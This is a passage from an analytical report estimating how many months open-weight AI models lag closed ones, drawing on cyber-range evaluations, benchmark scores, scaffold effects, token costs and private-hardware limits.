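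The second part was the 32-step exercise on a simulated company network that AISI had already used to study token budgets. The exercise would take an expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in security.

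AISI has far fewer long exercises than short tasks and treats them as weaker evidence, but other tests show the same pattern. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2 had comparable technical depth on limited tasks but solved none of the long scenarios in one of its suites, where GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) identifies sustained execution, rather than technique, as the main gap. GLM-5.2 also trailed in coding, scoring 13.0 on SWE-Marathon, a set of very long tasks, while the newer Opus 4.8 scored 26.0, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026).

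AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do, so a determined user might get past step 11 with a scaffold that manages a long history better. But a better scaffold is more likely to help an agent that lost track of its plan than one that lacked the skill to continue, and the record of a run does not show which of these made the agent stall.

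AISI also repeated the short tasks, using its full set of 96, with the token limit raised twentyfold to 50 million for both open-weight and closed models. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before, so the lag on short tasks did not change. This counts against the idea that larger budgets always favour closed models, at least for leading open-weight models on tasks of this length.

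The newer Kimi K3 has no comparable estimate expressed in months. A preliminary assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it performed significantly below the most recent closed models on security tests.

### Converting points into months

The effective lag, which includes scaffolds and inference-time compute, depends on how much each side gains. Suppose the best closed models gain r index points a month, and that extra help adds a points to the open-weight model and b points to the closed one. Then

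effective lag = plain lag + (b − a) / r.

The table shows an illustrative case in which the open-weight model starts 8 points and four months behind, so r is 2 points a month. The gains are invented because Epoch AI lists index scores by model, not by scaffold.

| Setup | Open-weight gain | Closed gain | Remaining gap | Effective lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 0 | 0 | 8 points | 4 months |
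| Only the open-weight model helped | 3 | 0 | 5 points | 2.5 months |
| Both helped equally | 3 | 3 | 8 points | 4 months |
| Both helped, closed model gains more | 3 | 5 | 10 points | 5 months |

The same 3-point gain for the open-weight model can therefore correspond to a lag of 2.5, 4 or 5 months. The 2.5-month figure applies to the spread of an existing ability, and the 4- and 5-month figures apply to the question of who is ahead.

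The result is also sensitive to r, because a scaffold that adds the same number of points removes less lag when closed models improve faster. The index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about one point a month. By November it had reached 174 with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is more than two points a month, although Epoch AI refits the index as new scores arrive, so the two periods may not be exactly comparable. A 3-point gain would have removed three months of lag at the earlier pace, but it removes less than a month and a half at the recent one.

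Time horizons allow a similar calculation without an index. Mozilla estimates that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months and is 1.74 times as long as that of open-weight models. The lag is then 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or 4.4 months. A scaffold that made the open-weight model's horizon 20% longer would remove 1.4 months. To remove the whole lag, it would have to make the horizon 74% longer without lengthening that of the closed models.

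Closed models can gain just as much from extra inference-time compute. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives GLM-5 a lag of 5.7 months on security tasks. It also reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model retried its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens. If horizons double every 5.7 months, as they have since 2024, this gain equals about ten months of progress. GLM-5 would be nearly 16 months behind if the extra tokens did not help it, and still 5.7 months behind if they multiplied its horizon by the same factor. Ten months is probably an overestimate, because retrying only the failed tasks gives the model a second chance as well as a larger budget.

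### The small model that beat Claude Sonnet 4.6

The most striking one-sided comparison involves Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough for a private user to run. *How a Small Open Model Beat a Frontier LLM* (Sukhareva, 2026) reports that an independent researcher ran it in Claude Code and reached 90.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The published score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, is 79.6%.

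| Comparison on SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's published score | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Qwen in the engineered setup, Sonnet as published | 90.0% | 79.6% |
| Both in the engineered setup | 90.0% | no result |

In the first row, Qwen is still behind by 12 tasks out of 500. In the second row, the lag is gone. The third row lacks the result needed to show whether Qwen really overtook Sonnet.

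The 90.0% figure is also second-hand. Sukhareva does not name the researcher or say how many attempts the agent had, how long it could run, or whether it could reach the internet. Claude Code alone is unlikely to explain the 13-point gain, since Liu and Han found almost no average difference between it and mini-swe-agent. Repeated attempts, tuning on the benchmark's own tasks, and access to the published fixes could each have contributed.

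CAISI measured 89.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 87.1% for Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark, though its scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Taken at face value, the result means that a model with 27 billion parameters matched one of the strongest closed models of the spring. Other tests do not show this, and Sukhareva adds that developers did not find the small model that good in use. The result is better evidence that SWE-bench Verified is no longer very informative than that the lag has disappeared.

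Sukhareva's article describes another, more informative case, in which a developer tried to reproduce the 53.5% that Alibaba had published for Qwen on SWE-Bench Pro. With a scaffold that offered only a command line, the model scored about 28%. Adding one tool for editing files nearly doubled the score, to 50.7%, which was still below the published result.

The measured lags mostly compare published scores or results from scaffolds that already work well, so they include much of what a good scaffold can add. MiniMax-M3's published 80.5% on SWE-bench Verified, for instance, came from runs in Claude Code. A user who starts with a poor scaffold has a longer lag than the published estimates suggest. They may need the gains from a better scaffold just to get down to four months, and can't then subtract the same gains again.

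Closed models' scores also vary with the setup. DeepSeek reported 82.7% for its open-weight V4 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1. That is above the 78.9% that Opus 4.8 scores in Claude Code on the official leaderboard, but below the 85.0% that Opus 4.8 has in DeepSeek's own comparison. Whether V4 Flash counts as having caught up therefore depends on a difference of two or three tasks out of 89.

Sukhareva's figures also allow a rough comparison in which both closed and open-weight models use their native scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 5.1 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, a generic scaffold, and Opus 4.7 scored 2.8 points higher in Claude Code. Kimi K3 scored 3.3 points higher in its native scaffold than in a generic one other than Terminus 2. If gains of about this size are typical, the lag stays roughly the same when both kinds of models use native scaffolds.

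### The same money on both sides

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an open-weight model's tokens are cheaper. At the prices AISI used, a run of 100 million tokens on the long exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, a user could buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or 7 billion from DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Mozilla reports that DeepSeek later raised its price for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. Even if the whole run had cost 4.6 times as much, $85 would still buy about 1.5 billion tokens.

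On tasks that both models can do, the open-weight model is cheaper. AISI compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so more attempts would not have improved the results. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

On the long exercise, the extra tokens could extend a run or start new ones. Extending a run helps an agent that is still making progress when it reaches its limit. GLM-5.2 stopped making progress well before its limit, so another 85 million tokens in the same run would probably add little.

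Fresh runs help if the agent does not always stall in the same place. DeepSeek V4-Pro could make 71 full runs for the price of one with Opus. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of getting past the point where the others stop. The chance that at least one of the 71 does so is 1 − 0.99^71, or 51%. With a 0.1% chance per run, it is 7%, and it is zero if the model lacks a skill that the step requires. GLM-5.2 could make slightly fewer than two runs for the same money, which would raise a 1% chance to less than 2%.

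Equal spending therefore favours the cheapest model rather than the best open-weight one, and only where failures vary from run to run. A model that gets past one obstacle would again need many attempts at each later one to finish the task.

AISI has not published results for such budgets, so it is unknown how much of the lag $85 of DeepSeek tokens would remove. Another test by Epoch AI shows that an open-weight model can produce results with a large budget. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. That is more than twenty times what AISI's runs with GLM-5.2 cost. The test did not include a closed model with the same budget, so it does not measure the lag.

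### What fits on private hardware

These prices are for models run in a data centre. On private machines, memory determines which models can run. The table gives the memory needed for the weights alone, at one byte per parameter and when compressed to half a byte.

| Model | Parameters | One byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 753 GB | 377 GB |
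| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 35 GB | 18 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 14 GB |

An RTX 5090, the largest consumer graphics card of its generation, has 32 GB of memory. A server with eight H200 data-centre cards has about 1,100 GB, enough for GLM-5.2 but not for Kimi K3.1 Pro at one byte per parameter. The lags of two to eight months are all for models of GLM-5.2's class or larger. A company or a well-funded criminal group can run these models privately, but a person with one graphics card cannot.

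Mozilla reports that in September 2026, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one that fits on a single graphics card scored 23 points below. The best open-weight model of any size trailed the closed leader by only 3 points.

Memory also limits repeated attempts. Several attempts can share one copy of the weights, but each needs room for its own record. If a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 20 GB of a 32 GB card and the record of a long run needs 4 GB, the card can handle three attempts at once. A user who wants six has to run them in two batches or halve the length of each record, which can hurt performance. In Lewis's experiment, a small context window more than halved the number of tasks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved. Vaughan (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, expects that the model can handle most programming tasks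 locally because of its published 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but that score therefore depends partly on having enough memory.

Speed is the other limit. *Qwopus-3.6-27B-Coder*, a modified version of the Qwen model, writes about 100 tokens a second on an RTX 5090 when it is compressed and uses a technique that predicts several tokens at once. At that rate, writing 50,000 tokens for each of ten consecutive attempts takes 1.4 hours, plus the time to read files and run tests. With reasoning switched off, the model solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

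Reading takes longer than writing when the budget is large. A machine that reads an assumed 2,000 tokens a second needs 14 hours for 100 million tokens and 41 days for 7 billion. Storing earlier calculations makes this much shorter, because most of the record stays the same from one step to the next. But a private user still can't match the 7 billion tokens that $85 buys from a hosting company.

### The 139-fold difference on one local model

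The choice of scaffold affects these limits. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B on their own hardware in seven scaffolds, with the same task each time. The agent had to find an issue in an online code repository, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder.

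The run with the fewest input tokens used 17,416, in a small scaffold called Tau. The run with the most used 2,418,828, or 139 times as many, in Codex. Both completed the task. At 2,000 tokens a second, reading the input would take 9 seconds for the first run and 20 minutes for the second.

Most of this difference comes from one unusual run. Codex was connected to a server with 44 tools for working with the repository, and Codex sent all 44 descriptions with every request. The model made 108 tool calls before it finished. Without that server, the same model in Codex used 83,247 tokens. Across the completed runs that used only the command line, the scaffold that used the most tokens used about 18 times as many as the one that used the fewest.

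Runs of an identical setup typically varied by a factor of 1.5, and once by more than 5. This variation alone can't explain a factor of 18. But the study covers a single short task that needs few of the features larger scaffolds offer, so the difference could be smaller on long coding work.

If one scaffold solves as many tasks as another with a fifth of the tokens, a private user's machine can make roughly five attempts in the time the other scaffold needs for one. Those extra attempts may be worth more than any feature of the larger scaffold. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Georgi Gerganov, a maintainer at the open-source group ggml-org, says that he uses Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for "small mundane tasks", in a version of Pi stripped of everything he doesn't need. The task in the experiment was also fairly small and mundane.

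### The lag of models for consumer machines

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year. This is Epoch AI's latest estimate in months for such models.

The general index suggests that this was still about right in early 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. Its score has an error range of 4 to 7 points, which could change the estimated lag by several months. A user who compresses the model to fit on one card would probably get a somewhat lower score than the hosted version.

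A private user with one graphics card therefore starts with two to three times the four-month lag of the best open-weight models. The gains could still be larger for such a user, because small models lose more in scaffolds that don't suit them. But part of this gain only restores the model's published score. The rest would have to be very large to make up ten months, especially given how fast closed models have recently improved.

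Scaffolds may not close much of the gap on tasks that neither open-weight nor closed models were trained for. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing a graphic or building an interactive data tool. No model was reliable enough to replace Epoch's staff. According to Mantell and Stewart, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

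### Closed models that nobody outside can test

All these lags start from a closed model's release date, but its developer had the model earlier. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. Epoch AI adds that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety or commercial reasons. Each lag is therefore a lower bound on the lag behind the best model that exists.

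The hidden part of the lag could be large compared with what scaffolds remove. If Anthropic had used a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 internally for three months before its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in December would have been six months instead of three. In the illustrative example, a 3-point gain for the open-weight model alone would offset only half of that difference.

The public date is the right one for someone choosing between models they can use. The earlier date matters more to a government that wants to know how long it has between a dangerous ability first appearing and spreading to anyone with enough hardware. If the developer tells the government about the ability before release, the government has longer to prepare than the public lag, but if the developer tells nobody, only the developer benefits from the extra months.
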